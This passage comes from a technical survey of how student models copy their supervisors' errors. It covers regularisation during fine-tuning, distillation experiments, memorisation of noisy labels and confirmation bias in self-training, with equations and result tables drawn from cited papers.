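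In some cases the student reaches the best rate even though the supervisor's error does not fall as n grows. The supervisor's predictions still contain the true pattern, and the student's penalty removes much of the noise around it.

A student can also improve the rate when the supervisor's error comes mainly from bias, even if the supervisor's labels had no noise. This requires a student with more features than its supervisor and a smooth enough target. Medvedev and colleagues' narrow supervisors are a similar case. They are the best possible for their width, but a wider model could do better, so their students can improve on them.

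With a nearly unlimited supply of weak labels, the penalty no longer affects the student's rate in this model, and the student's number of features has to limit the copying instead. Wu, Chen and colleagues add the penalty to a sum over all examples, so each new label reduces the penalty's relative weight. They note that their analysis does not directly describe early stopping.

### Weight decay during fine-tuning

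The results for ridge regression describe a student after the penalty has had time to take full effect. If the student starts at zero and trains with a penalty for a time t, its coefficient is

s(t) = λg/(λ + ρ) · (1 − exp(−(λ + ρ)t))

When ρt is much smaller than 1, this is almost the same as early stopping without a penalty. Fine-tuning runs are often short enough for this to apply.

Developers commonly train language models with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, the decay multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.00001 × 0.1, or 0.999999, at each step. At that rate, decay shrinks the weights by only 0.1% in a thousand steps and takes about 105,000 steps to shrink them by 10%. Many fine-tuning runs also lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the decay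 further.

Training on the labels can move the weights much more than weight decay can. AdamW changes a weight by very roughly the learning rate at each step, so a thousand steps in the same direction could move it by about 0.01. Over the same steps, decay would reduce a weight of 0.02 by only 0.00002. Setting the decay to 0.1 instead of zero is therefore unlikely to stop a student from copying errors in a run of this length.

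Raising weight decay a hundredfold would have a clear effect, but it would pull the weights towards zero instead of towards their pretrained values. This could erase the knowledge that lets a pretrained student improve on its supervisor.

### Penalties on the distance from the starting weights

A developer can avoid this problem by penalising the squared distance between the current weights and the starting weights. If the student's coefficient along a direction is s₀ before fine-tuning, training to convergence with this penalty gives

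s = (λg + ρs₀) / (λ + ρ)

The student keeps most of its pretrained coefficient along slow directions and takes most of the supervisor's along fast ones. Early stopping mixes the two coefficients in different proportions.

The pretrained student in the earlier example started with coefficients of 1.2 and 0. With a distance penalty of ρ = 0.5, it ends with 1.0 and 0.006, for a squared error of about 0.00003. The best stopping time gave about 0.00001. Ordinary ridge can do no better than 0.0214 at convergence, because its final solution doesn't depend on the starting point. But the distance penalty also preserves the pretrained model's mistakes, so it works this well only when the starting point is good.

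*Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) reports tests of a distance penalty on image networks. It also proves that, for very wide networks trained with squared error, the penalty gives the same result as ridge regression on a fixed set of features. In the experiments, networks learned to tell handwritten fives from eights, or aeroplanes from cars, with some of the training labels flipped at random. The penalty gave much lower test error than unrestricted training and about the same as early stopping.

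They also tried a method that gives each training example its own adjustable number, bᵢ. The network fits the example's label with

f(xᵢ) + λbᵢ

where f is the network's output and λ is now a constant that the developer chooses. The number bᵢ can absorb part of a wrong label, and the developer discards it after training. For very wide networks, Hu and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to the distance penalty. They then used it to train a larger network, ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The table shows test accuracy with the cross-entropy loss.

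| Share of wrong training labels | Early stopping | Extra number per example, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 20% | 89.7% | 92.1% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| 60% | 79.1% | 82.6% |

Accuracy in the last epoch was almost as high as in the best one, so exactly when training stopped mattered little. The developer still had to choose λ. Hu and colleagues think this network probably falls outside their theory, so the equivalence with a distance penalty may not hold for it.

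These networks started from random weights, and their wrong labels were random. At 60% noise on CIFAR-10, the correct class was still the most common label, at 40% versus about 7% for each wrong class. The results are therefore weak evidence about a pretrained language model whose supervisor makes systematic errors. In the linear theory, a distance penalty would not stop a student from copying errors that lie along directions it learns quickly.

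### Low-rank updates, learning rates and label smoothing

Low-rank fine-tuning restricts which changes the student can make. It freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an update of rank 16 has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The added product usually starts at zero, so weight decay on these numbers pulls the student back towards the pretrained model. But at EleutherAI's learning rate of 0.00008, a decay of 0.1 would shrink them by only about 0.8% in a thousand steps.

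A low rank prevents copying only if the supervisor's errors require more complicated changes to the model than the task does. An error that follows a rule such as "reverse the answer if the text is long" may require very little change to a model that already represents text length. Too low a rank can also prevent useful learning. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that Burns and colleagues found substantially larger gains from training the whole model than from training only its final linear layer.

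In the linear theory, reducing the learning rate has the same effect as training for less time. The rate has a similar effect when the student sees each example only once. In Wu, Bartlett and colleagues' bounds for such training, halving the initial rate is roughly equivalent to doubling a ridge penalty.

A single pass over the data is not always equivalent to several passes that stop early. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues constructed a problem with one useful feature and a huge number of faint ones. When a model trains repeatedly on the same n examples, it fits part of the labels using the faint features, and its error stays at or above the order of n^(−0.2) no matter when training stops. A single pass reduces the error to the order of (log n)/n. For 10,000 examples, these rates are about 0.16 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The labels can be free of noise, so the gap does not depend on copied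 errors.

Label smoothing makes labels less confident. With a strength of 0.1, a "yes" label becomes a probability of 0.95 and a "no" becomes 0.05. For a linear student trained with squared error on balanced labels of +1 and −1, smoothing multiplies every label by 0.9, so the student's output shrinks by the same factor and its yes-or-no answers don't change. With cross-entropy, smoothing changes how much each example affects the weights during training, so its effect is harder to predict. With either loss, a smoothed wrong label still favours the wrong answer. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues can change which answer the target favours, because it mixes in the student's own answer.

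There is little evidence about how these controls affect pretrained language models. EleutherAI's low-rank runs and Shi and colleagues' full training differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of any one choice. A clearer test would train the same student on the same weak labels with several strengths of each control, then compare each control's best result with the result of stopping at the best time. The weak labels would also need to include systematic errors.

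## Distillation: how closely longer training makes a student match its teacher

In distillation, copying is often the aim. A developer trains a student model to give the same answers as a teacher model that is more expensive to run. Closer copying can help if the teacher is more accurate than the student could become on its own, even though the student also picks up some of the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher is no better than the student, distillation is more like weak-to-strong training, and closer copying can lower accuracy.

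### Soft labels and the distillation loss

A hard label names a single class, such as "cat". In distillation the teacher usually supplies soft labels, which give a probability for every class. A network computes these from a score zₖ for each class k:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A higher temperature τ spreads the probability more evenly. With scores of 6, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2% at τ = 1, but 63%, 23% and 14% at τ = 4.

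If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and r for the student's, the distillation loss for one example is

L = −τ² Σₖ pₖ log rₖ

The factor τ² keeps training steps roughly the same size when the temperature changes. The loss is lowest only when r equals p, which requires the student to reproduce all the teacher's probabilities, including those on wrong answers. Developers often add a second term that rewards the true label.

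### Agreement and accuracy

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished the student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how well it matches its teacher. Earlier work had tended to confuse the two. They mostly left true labels out of the loss so that the student could learn only from the teacher.

In the simplest test, the teacher was a small network that had trained on only 200 handwritten digits and was about 85% accurate. The student, an identical network, trained on the teacher's labels for a much larger set of images. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test set, so it must have repeated more than 90% of the teacher's mistakes. Its accuracy was no better than the teacher's.

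The results differed for ResNet-56, a deeper image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Here too the student had the same architecture as its teacher (self-distillation). Trained on the original images alone, the student was more accurate than its teacher. Adding synthetic images raised its agreement with the teacher on test images, though to less than 80%, and lowered its accuracy towards the teacher's. When the teacher was instead an ensemble of three networks with averaged predictions, agreement and accuracy both rose. The ensemble was more accurate than the student, so matching it more closely helped. Each student trained for 300 epochs, so adding images also added training steps, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

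Stanton and colleagues also distilled classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Because there are only two possible labels, the formula from the first section gives the share of the teacher's errors that the student repeated, shown in the last column.

| Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement | Teacher's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
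| 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 65% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 74% |
| 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 77% |

The student of the best teacher repeated the largest share of its teacher's errors but was still the most accurate of the three. As a share of all reviews, the repeated errors hardly changed, from 13.4% to 13.7%. The larger ensembles made fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may have been on difficult reviews that the student would have misjudged anyway.

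### A second teacher as a control

Accurate models often agree even if neither learned from the other. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student in exactly the same way from an independently trained teacher, then measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. If the first student agrees with the first teacher no more often than the second student does, there is no sign that the first student copied anything specific to its teacher.

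On CIFAR-100, the second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first student did, so most of the agreement came from what networks of this kind learn in common. This control probably understates copying. Two teachers with the same architecture and training data will share some mistakes, and a student that learns a shared mistake from its own teacher will also match the other teacher. The comparison model from the first section avoids this problem because it trains on true labels.

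### Why long training can leave a large gap

Stanton and colleagues (2021) found that longer training raised agreement between student and teacher only slightly. They distilled ResNet-20, a small network, into a student with the same architecture. Agreement on the training images rose from 78.95% after 300 epochs to 83.3% after 5,000, with only about two points of the increase coming after the first 1,000 epochs. At that rate, the student would need more than 30,000 further epochs to match its teacher on every training image.

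Even this small increase may not come entirely from the extra epochs. The 300-epoch run used weight decay, and the longer runs did not. Without updates from the data, decay at these settings would have shrunk a weight by roughly 95% over 300 epochs, far more than in a typical fine-tuning run, where it has little time to act. Removing decay could have let the student fit its labels more closely.

The student could have matched the teacher perfectly, since the teacher's own weights were a possible solution. To find out why training did not reach such a solution, the researchers started the student from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With up to 25% of the teacher's weights in the blend, the trained student still disagreed with the teacher on many images. With 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. They concluded that the main obstacle is optimisation, because gradient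 descent from a distant starting point settles in a region where the loss is higher than it could be.

Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights did not make it match the teacher more closely, and agreement on test images was about 77% either way. If a developer fine-tunes a teacher and a student language model from the same pretrained weights, the two models' weights may be much closer together, because fine-tuning often changes weights only a little. Such a student could copy its teacher far more closely than these image networks did.

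Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, also found that differences between student and teacher persist. When an image classifier had low confidence in an answer, its student usually had even lower confidence. This pattern remained on two image datasets after about twice as much training. It should eventually disappear in a linear model, so the students either needed far more training or, as Stanton and colleagues suggest, had settled in a poor solution.

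### How self-distillation can filter out errors

A self-distilled student is often more accurate than its teacher, although it has no new information about the task. The improvement must come from how the student differs from the teacher.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explained this for models that fit their labels under a penalty, as in ridge regression. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, a penalty of strength ρ keeps a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the labels' coefficient. A student that fits the teacher's outputs under the same penalty keeps that fraction of what the teacher kept. After k rounds of training, including the teacher's, the remaining fraction is

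(λ / (λ + ρ))ᵏ

With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 and a penalty of 0.05, one round keeps 95% of the fast direction and 17% of the slow one. Three rounds keep 86% and 0.5%, which helps if the slow direction contains mostly noise. After 20 rounds, only 38% of the fast direction is left, and the model is also losing information it needs for the task. In the paper, the penalty also grows from round to round, because each model has to fit its labels to the same tolerance while the labels shrink. Eventually the model outputs zero for every input. In experiments with image networks, test accuracy similarly rose and then fell over more than ten rounds.

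Nagarajan and colleagues derived a version for gradient descent. Suppose the teacher trains for time T on labels with coefficient y, and the student then trains for time t on the teacher's outputs. The student's coefficient is

s = (1 − exp(−λt)) (1 − exp(−λT)) y

Each factor is the filter that a single early-stopped run applies. With the same two eigenvalues and both training times equal to 10, the student learns 99.99% of the fast coefficient and 0.9% of the slow one. A single model stopped after learning the same amount of the fast coefficient would have learned 8.9% of the slow one, about ten times as much.

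Swapping the two training times leaves the result unchanged. If the student trains much longer, its factor approaches 1 and it becomes a copy of the teacher. If the teacher trains much longer, it fits the original labels completely, and the student learns what it would have learned from those labels directly. In this model, the student benefits from double filtering only if teacher and student both stop early.

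The two papers seem to disagree about early stopping because the term refers to a different procedure in each. Mobahi and colleagues use it for a single fit with a looser tolerance, which amounts to a stronger ridge penalty, and argue that its effect differs from that of self-distillation and can even be the opposite. Nagarajan and colleagues, who mean ending gradient descent sooner, argue that distillation strengthens the effect of early stopping. With either procedure, one fit can favour the fast direction over the slow one by at most the ratio of their eigenvalues (100 in the example). Two successive fits can raise this to 10,000, so distillation can separate the directions more sharply than any single stopping time.

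Nagarajan and colleagues tested the filtering explanation on CIFAR-100 after randomly changing 20% of the training labels. A ResNet-56 teacher reached 69.8% accuracy on the test images, and an identical student reached 72.7%. The teacher fitted 99.9% of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, but it had low confidence in the wrong ones. Its soft labels therefore still gave some information about which training labels were wrong, and the student had even less confidence in those labels. Not all of the 2.9-point gain comes from filtering out wrong labels, because the same method gained 2.0 points on the original labels.

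The wrong labels in this experiment were random, so the experiment does not show that self-distillation removes systematic errors. In the linear theory, an error along a fast direction passes through both filters almost unchanged. The students corrected some of the teacher's mistakes but also made new ones.

### Teachers that have not learned enough

Filtering is harmful when it removes something useful. If the teacher has learned only 60% of a useful coefficient, a student that starts from zero can learn at most 60% of it, and learns only 36% if it applies the same filter again.

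Nagarajan and colleagues distilled students from two ResNet-56 teachers, one that fitted all its CIFAR-100 training labels and another that fitted only half. Distillation helped the first teacher's student and hurt the second's. Switching to the original labels partway through training hurt the first student and helped the second.

Their results for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, loosely fit this explanation. Each row describes a teacher and a student of the same size.

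| Task and model size | Teacher's fit to its training labels | Teacher's test accuracy | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, small | 100.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| News topics, small | 96.3% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Duplicate questions, medium | 92.3% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| Sentence inference, medium | 88.2% | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| Duplicate questions, small | 85.0% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Sentence inference, small | 72.1% | 69.9% | 69.9% |

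Only the student whose teacher had fitted every training label beat its teacher. The differences are small, though, and across the other five tasks, the student's shortfall does not grow steadily as the teacher's fit gets worse. On one image dataset, a student gained half a point from a teacher that had fitted only 89% of its labels. A poor fit is therefore a warning sign, but it does not reliably predict that distillation will hurt.

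### How long to train the teacher

A teacher can also train for too long. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?*, point out that a large enough network eventually reproduces its hard training labels exactly, so its soft labels on those examples add no information. This argument applies when the student trains on the teacher's own training data, since even a fully trained teacher still provides new information on new inputs.

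In one experiment, a large network was trained on CIFAR-100 for between 40 and 200 epochs, and each version was used to teach a five-layer student. The teacher showed no sign of overfitting as training went on, but the 80-epoch version produced the best student.

*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10. The student in this table was a very small network that had an 8.8% error when trained without a teacher. The loss in these experiments also included the true labels.

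| Teacher | Teacher's epochs | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-16-3 | 200 | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| WideResNet-16-3 | 65 | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| WideResNet-16-3 | 35 | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| DenseNet-100-24 | 200 | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| DenseNet-100-24 | 50 | 5.4% | 8.0% |

The most accurate teacher, the fully trained DenseNet, gave its student no benefit. Stopping that teacher early reduced the student's error by 0.7 points, well beyond the variation between runs. For the smaller WideResNet, the difference between 200 and 65 epochs was within that variation. Cho and Hariharan think that a small student cannot represent what a large, fully trained teacher has learned, and that an early-stopped teacher is easier to imitate.

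Another way to bridge such a gap is to distil the large teacher into a medium-sized model, then distil that model into the student. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a survey, notes that this can help but may also pass errors from one stage to the next. Cho and Hariharan found no benefit from it on CIFAR-10, where the student's error was 8.0% with or without the intermediate model.

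They also describe early-stopped distillation, which is easy to confuse with shorter training. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, distillation at first improved a ResNet-18 student's accuracy but later began to reduce it, so they removed the teacher partway through and continued training on the true labels alone. With a ResNet-34 teacher, this lowered the student's error from 30.8% to 29.2%, compared with 30.2% for a student trained without a teacher. A developer without true labels could not use this method.

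Li, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?*, found that training an image-generating teacher for longer led the student to copy it more closely. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over many small steps, and distillation can train a student to do this in one. The study used a form of distillation that compares only the overall distributions of images that teacher and student produce. The student can therefore turn a given piece of noise into a different image from the teacher's, provided that its images as a whole have the right distribution.

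To measure how far students used this freedom, the researchers gave teacher and student the same noise and calculated the average squared distance between their images, D. They then re-paired the two sets of images to make this distance as small as possible, which gave D*. The pairing inefficiency is

D/D* − 1

The measure is zero if the student's original pairing is already the best one, and a low value means the student closely copied the teacher's pairing. The teachers trained on handwritten digits for different lengths of time, and every student then trained for 50,000 iterations.

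| Teacher's training iterations | Pairing inefficiency |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.05 |
| 2,048 | 0.389 |
| 4,096 | 0.237 |
| 8,192 | 0.0367 |

Li and colleagues suggest that a better-trained teacher captures finer structure in the data, which leaves the student less room to rearrange the images. They call their evidence correlational. The result also does not show that longer-trained teachers pass on more mistakes, because the students copied a way of matching noise to images, which is not an error.

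Cho and Hariharan's explanation would suggest the opposite trend, with longer-trained teachers harder to copy. The students' starting points may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' students began with their teacher's weights, while Cho and Hariharan's were separate and usually much smaller networks.

### When very long training helps

The strongest evidence for long distillation comes from *Knowledge distillation* (Beyer, Zhai and colleagues, 2021). The ImageNet teacher was a large network with 83.0% accuracy, and the student was a ResNet-50, which takes about a tenth as much compute to run.

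| Student's training epochs | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 300 | 80.30% |
| 1,200 | 81.54% |
| 4,800 | 82.18% |
| 9,600 | 82.31% |

Training the student 32 times as long closed about three quarters of the remaining gap to the teacher. On several smaller datasets the student eventually reached the teacher's accuracy, and it did not overfit even after a million epochs.

Long training worked only because the student kept receiving new labels. At each step, the researchers randomly cropped the images, often blended two together, and gave the teacher and student exactly the same picture. The teacher's output is a valid target for any picture, however distorted, because the student's task is to reproduce the teacher's function. When the researchers calculated the teacher's labels once per image and reused them, the ImageNet student began to overfit after 600 epochs. On a small dataset of flowers,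 students trained on fixed labels reached a much lower distillation loss but did worse on new images. A student trained on the original hard labels for the same long schedule also overfitted.

Stanton and colleagues also gave the teacher and student the same images, and still found large differences between their predictions. The results are compatible because Beyer and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement between teacher and student. A teacher with 83.0% accuracy and a student with 82.31% could in principle disagree on more than a third of images.

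Starting the student from pretrained weights raised its accuracy by more than two points in short runs, but the advantage disappeared by about 1,200 epochs. At 4,800 epochs, the student that had started from random weights was slightly ahead. When the teacher is better than the student, losing the student's initial knowledge does little harm. In weak-to-strong training, though, that knowledge may be the main reason the student can outperform its supervisor.

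### Language models and on-policy distillation

The advantage of long distillation is less clear for language models with plenty of training text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the study by Busbridge and colleagues mentioned earlier, compares distillation with ordinary training on the same number of tokens (word fragments). When that number was large, distillation matched ordinary training if the student had the best possible teacher, and did worse with any other.

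The paper notes that this contradicts Beyer and colleagues' advice to distil for as long as possible. The supply of true labels may explain the difference. In ordinary text, the token that comes next is a true label for each position, so a language model in pretraining can keep getting new ones. Beyer and colleagues had a fixed set of labelled images, but the teacher could label endless variations of them.

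A student that writes text also creates some of its own inputs, because each token depends on the ones before it. If it has trained only on text by its teacher, one unusual word can lead it into a passage unlike anything in its training data. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses itself, and the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each position serve as the labels. Developers often use a loss that reverses the roles of the two models:

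L = Σₖ rₖ log(rₖ/pₖ)

This loss is large when the student gives a high probability to a token to which the teacher gives a very low one, but it penalises the student much less for leaving out some of the teacher's alternatives. The student can therefore generate text that has a high probability under the teacher, even though its full probability distribution is still quite different from the teacher's.

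The student's responses change as it learns, so it keeps receiving new labels, much like the students in Beyer and colleagues' experiments. This should reduce the risk of memorising a fixed set of examples, but it does not protect the student from the teacher's systematic errors. If the teacher gives a high probability to a faulty step in a calculation, further training can make the student more likely to write that step.

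Long responses take a lot of compute, so a developer may cut each one off after a fixed number of tokens. This differs from early stopping, even when both remove the same number of labels. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and every response is 4,000 tokens long. Cutting the responses to 1,000 tokens or ending the run after 250 steps would each remove three quarters of the labels. The truncated run still updates the weights 1,000 times, but only on the openings of responses. The student may closely copy how the teacher sets up a problem, including its mistakes, without direct labels for the final answers. The shorter run covers whole responses but gives the student less time to copy them. If the student of a truncated run agrees less often with its teacher's final answers, the missing labels may be the reason, so a fair test of early stopping has to keep response length fixed.

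## Pseudo-labels and noisy labels: learning first, memorising later

Researchers can track the copying of errors more closely by putting known mistakes into the training labels and measuring when a network fits the correct labels and when it fits the wrong ones. This timing also matters in self-training, where a model labels new data for itself, because an error it copies can reappear in the next set of labels.

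### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in two image datasets with random ones. They trained a network with two layers of 4,096 units on handwritten digits and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In both cases, accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as the network fitted the random ones.

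A likely reason is that a network can learn many correct labels from one simple pattern but has to memorise each random mistake separately. In another test, Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks for a single epoch from different starting weights. Many real images were classified correctly by all 100 networks or by none, so some were clearly easier to learn than others. When the images were pure noise, they differed in difficulty no more than would be expected by chance.

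They also compared ways of slowing memorisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step, was the most effective. It made networks worse at fitting entirely random labels while hardly affecting their accuracy on real ones.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) explains the two phases by the same shift in pull that probably made students lose accuracy on hard signals. Correct labels dominate at first because they are the majority. Once the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on every example, each correct label pulls with a strength of only 0.1 and each wrong label with a strength of 0.9. If 20 of 100 labels are wrong, their combined pull is then 18, compared with 8 for the 80 correct labels.

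They proved that this happens even in a linear classifier with slightly fewer features than training examples. The inputs form two clusters, one for each class, and each cluster is much wider than the distance between their centres. Some of the labels are random. At first, gradient descent moves the classifier towards the correct boundary, and it gets better at predicting the true classes even of the wrongly labelled examples. With unlimited training, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

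### A guarantee for early stopping

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs form K tight clusters and that all inputs in a cluster have the same true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, those of different classes are at least δ apart, and in every cluster at most a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong. If

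ρ ≤ δ/8

and the network is wide enough, gradient descent very probably reaches a point where it gives the right answer for every input near a cluster centre. This includes the training examples with wrong labels. It takes at most about K steps, ignoring factors that depend on how distinct the clusters are.

Inputs in the same cluster are nearly identical, so the network first learns a single output for all of them, which is roughly their average label. Suppose the true label is 1 and a fraction ρ of the cluster has the label −1. The average is then 1 − 2ρ, which is closer to 1 than to −1 as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The theorem sets a stricter limit of a quarter. With ten evenly spaced classes, the limit drops to about 3%, because a single output number has to represent all ten.

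In practice, networks tolerate far more random noise than this. Li and colleagues replaced half of 50,000 handwritten-digit labels with random digits. When they stopped training early, the network still predicted the original label for nearly all training images. After 200 epochs, it had fitted the random labels almost perfectly and did much worse on new images.

They also showed why fitting the mistakes takes longer. To fit a wrong label, the network must give very different outputs for two nearly identical inputs. If the inputs are ε apart and the outputs must differ by δ, the weights have to move at least a distance proportional to δ/ε from where they started. The early-stopped network stays much closer to its starting weights when the clusters are tight, which also helps explain why Hu and colleagues got good results by penalising distance from those weights.

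The guarantee depends on the share of wrong labels in each cluster, not in the whole dataset. With two classes and 100 equal clusters, a supervisor could mislabel 20% of every cluster and the theorem would still apply. If it mislabelled only one cluster, but did so completely, just 1% of all labels would be wrong. The network would still learn that mistake in the early phase, along with the correct labels, because the cluster's average label would be wrong.

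### Holding the student to its earlier predictions

A developer who stops early also gives up whatever the network could still have learned from the correct labels. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this with early-learning regularization. For each training example, they keep a running average t of the probabilities the network has given so far:

t ← βt + (1 − β)p

Here p is the network's current prediction, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. The loss for one example is

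L = CE(p, y) + λ log(1 − p·t)

where y is the label, λ is the strength of the regularization, and p·t multiplies the two probabilities for each class and adds up the results. The second term gets lower as p·t approaches 1, so it pulls the network towards confident agreement with its own earlier answers.

Suppose there are two classes, both p and t give the true class a probability of 0.9, and λ is 3. The second term then adds a pull of 1.2 towards the true class. If the label is correct, the total pull towards the true class rises from 0.1 to 1.3. If the label is wrong, the first term pulls away from the true class with a strength of 0.9, but the second term outweighs it, leaving a net pull of 0.3 towards the true class.

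The table shows test accuracy for a ResNet-34 network. Random changes replace a label with any class, while class-dependent changes relabel examples of one class as a particular other class.

| Dataset and labels changed | Ordinary training | With early-learning regularization |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% at random | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% at random | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% at random | 53.8% | 73.9% |
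| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 80.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% at random | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 42.7% | 73.3% |

In all of these tests, the correct label was still the most common one for each class. Even when 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels were replaced at random, about 28% of the images in a class had the correct label, compared with 8% for each wrong label.

Like the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, this method reinforces whatever the network has learned so far. If the running average gives the true class a probability of only 0.1, the regularization term pushes the network further from the correct answer. The method can therefore protect a student only from errors the student did not learn in the early phase.

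### Errors that depend on the input

Human mistakes are less random than those in most of these experiments. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected labels for CIFAR images from human annotators and found that networks memorised the annotators' mistakes more easily than artificial ones at the same error rate. The human mistakes tended to be on ambiguous or misleading images. If a cat looks like a dog, the network can use the same features that misled the annotator, and may learn the mistake while it is still learning what dogs look like. Learning and memorising then overlap, so no stopping point cleanly separates them.

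Liu and colleagues also tested their method, early-learning regularization, on a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, with labels taken from the surrounding text. About 38.5% of these labels are wrong. The method raised accuracy from 69.1% to 72.9%, about half its gain on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels randomly changed. The datasets and networks differ too much for a clean comparison, but one would expect a smaller gain if some of the errors follow patterns in the images.

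Accuracy can also fall and then recover during training. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) points to this pattern, which is called epoch-wise double descent. A developer who stopped training at the first decline would miss the later improvement.

### Self-training and confirmation bias

In self-training, the supervisor is an earlier version of the student. A developer trains a model on a small set of true labels, then uses it to predict labels, called pseudo-labels, for a larger unlabelled set. The developer usually keeps only the high-confidence pseudo-labels, trains a new model on them and the true labels, and repeats the process with that model. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists methods that use one fixed confidence threshold, a separate threshold for each class, or a threshold that adjusts itself during training.

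Confidence filtering removes many mistakes, but not those the model makes with high confidence. Suppose a model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.96 and the threshold is 0.95. The model then trains on that class as if it were certainly correct, which pushes the probability closer to 1. In the next round, the mistake clears the threshold by a wider margin, and similar images with the same wrong label may now pass too.

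Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that plain pseudo-labelling makes image networks overfit their own incorrect labels in this way, a problem known as confirmation bias. They reduced it with two kinds of regularization. Mixup trains the network on a blend of two images and the same blend of their labels, which makes it harder to fit any single label exactly. They also required a minimum number of images with true labels in every batch, which matters when such images are rare. If only 500 of 50,000 images have true labels, more than a third of random batches of 100 will contain none, so those training steps have no true labels to counter the model's mistakes.

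*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias gets worse as true labels become scarcer. It also found that more accurate pseudo-labels early in training improved the final result, since early mistakes have more time to spread.

Another remedy is to start each round from fresh weights. *Self-Supervised Calibration of Scientific Instruments Using Physical Consistency Constraints* (2026) does this because errors from inaccurate early pseudo-labels could otherwise stay in the weights and influence the next set of labels. A reset doesn't correct the labels themselves, though, so the new model can relearn any mistakes still in them.

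### Rounds and steps per round

A developer using self-training must choose how many rounds to run and how long to train in each. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning people's preferences, keeps these choices separate. It holds the pseudo-labels fixed for a set number of epochs, then relabels the data and restarts the model from random weights.

The linear theory shows why total training time is not enough to describe such a run. As in self-distillation, each round that starts from zero and trains for a time t filters the labels again. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, k rounds keep a fraction

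(1 − exp(−λt))ᵏ

of the original labels' coefficient. The table divides the same total time of 20 in different ways, using the earlier eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01.

| Rounds | Time per round | Kept along the fast direction | Kept along the slow direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 18% |
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 5 | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 2 | 23% | Almost nothing |
| 20 | 1 | 0.01% | Almost nothing |

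Two or four rounds remove nearly all of the slow direction and little of the fast one, but ten short rounds remove most of the fast one too.

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in linear regression with more weights than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later one learns from its predecessor's outputs on new inputs. Every round removes some of the noise but also loses some of the true pattern, so the error on new inputs falls at first and then rises with further rounds.

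Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) add a third choice in *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*. After the last round, they pick the round whose pseudo-labels were most accurate on a validation set and train a new model from scratch on that round's labels. This final model can train for as long as good speech requires without producing further labels. But choosing the round requires true labels for the validation set.

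Filtering also affects how many rounds are useful. In *Self-Validated Learning for Particle Separation* (2025), which trained networks to outline individual particles in images, a model that accepted all its own labels collapsed on small particles in the second round. With a check that rejected doubtful labels, results kept improving for three rounds.

### When self-training provably corrects errors

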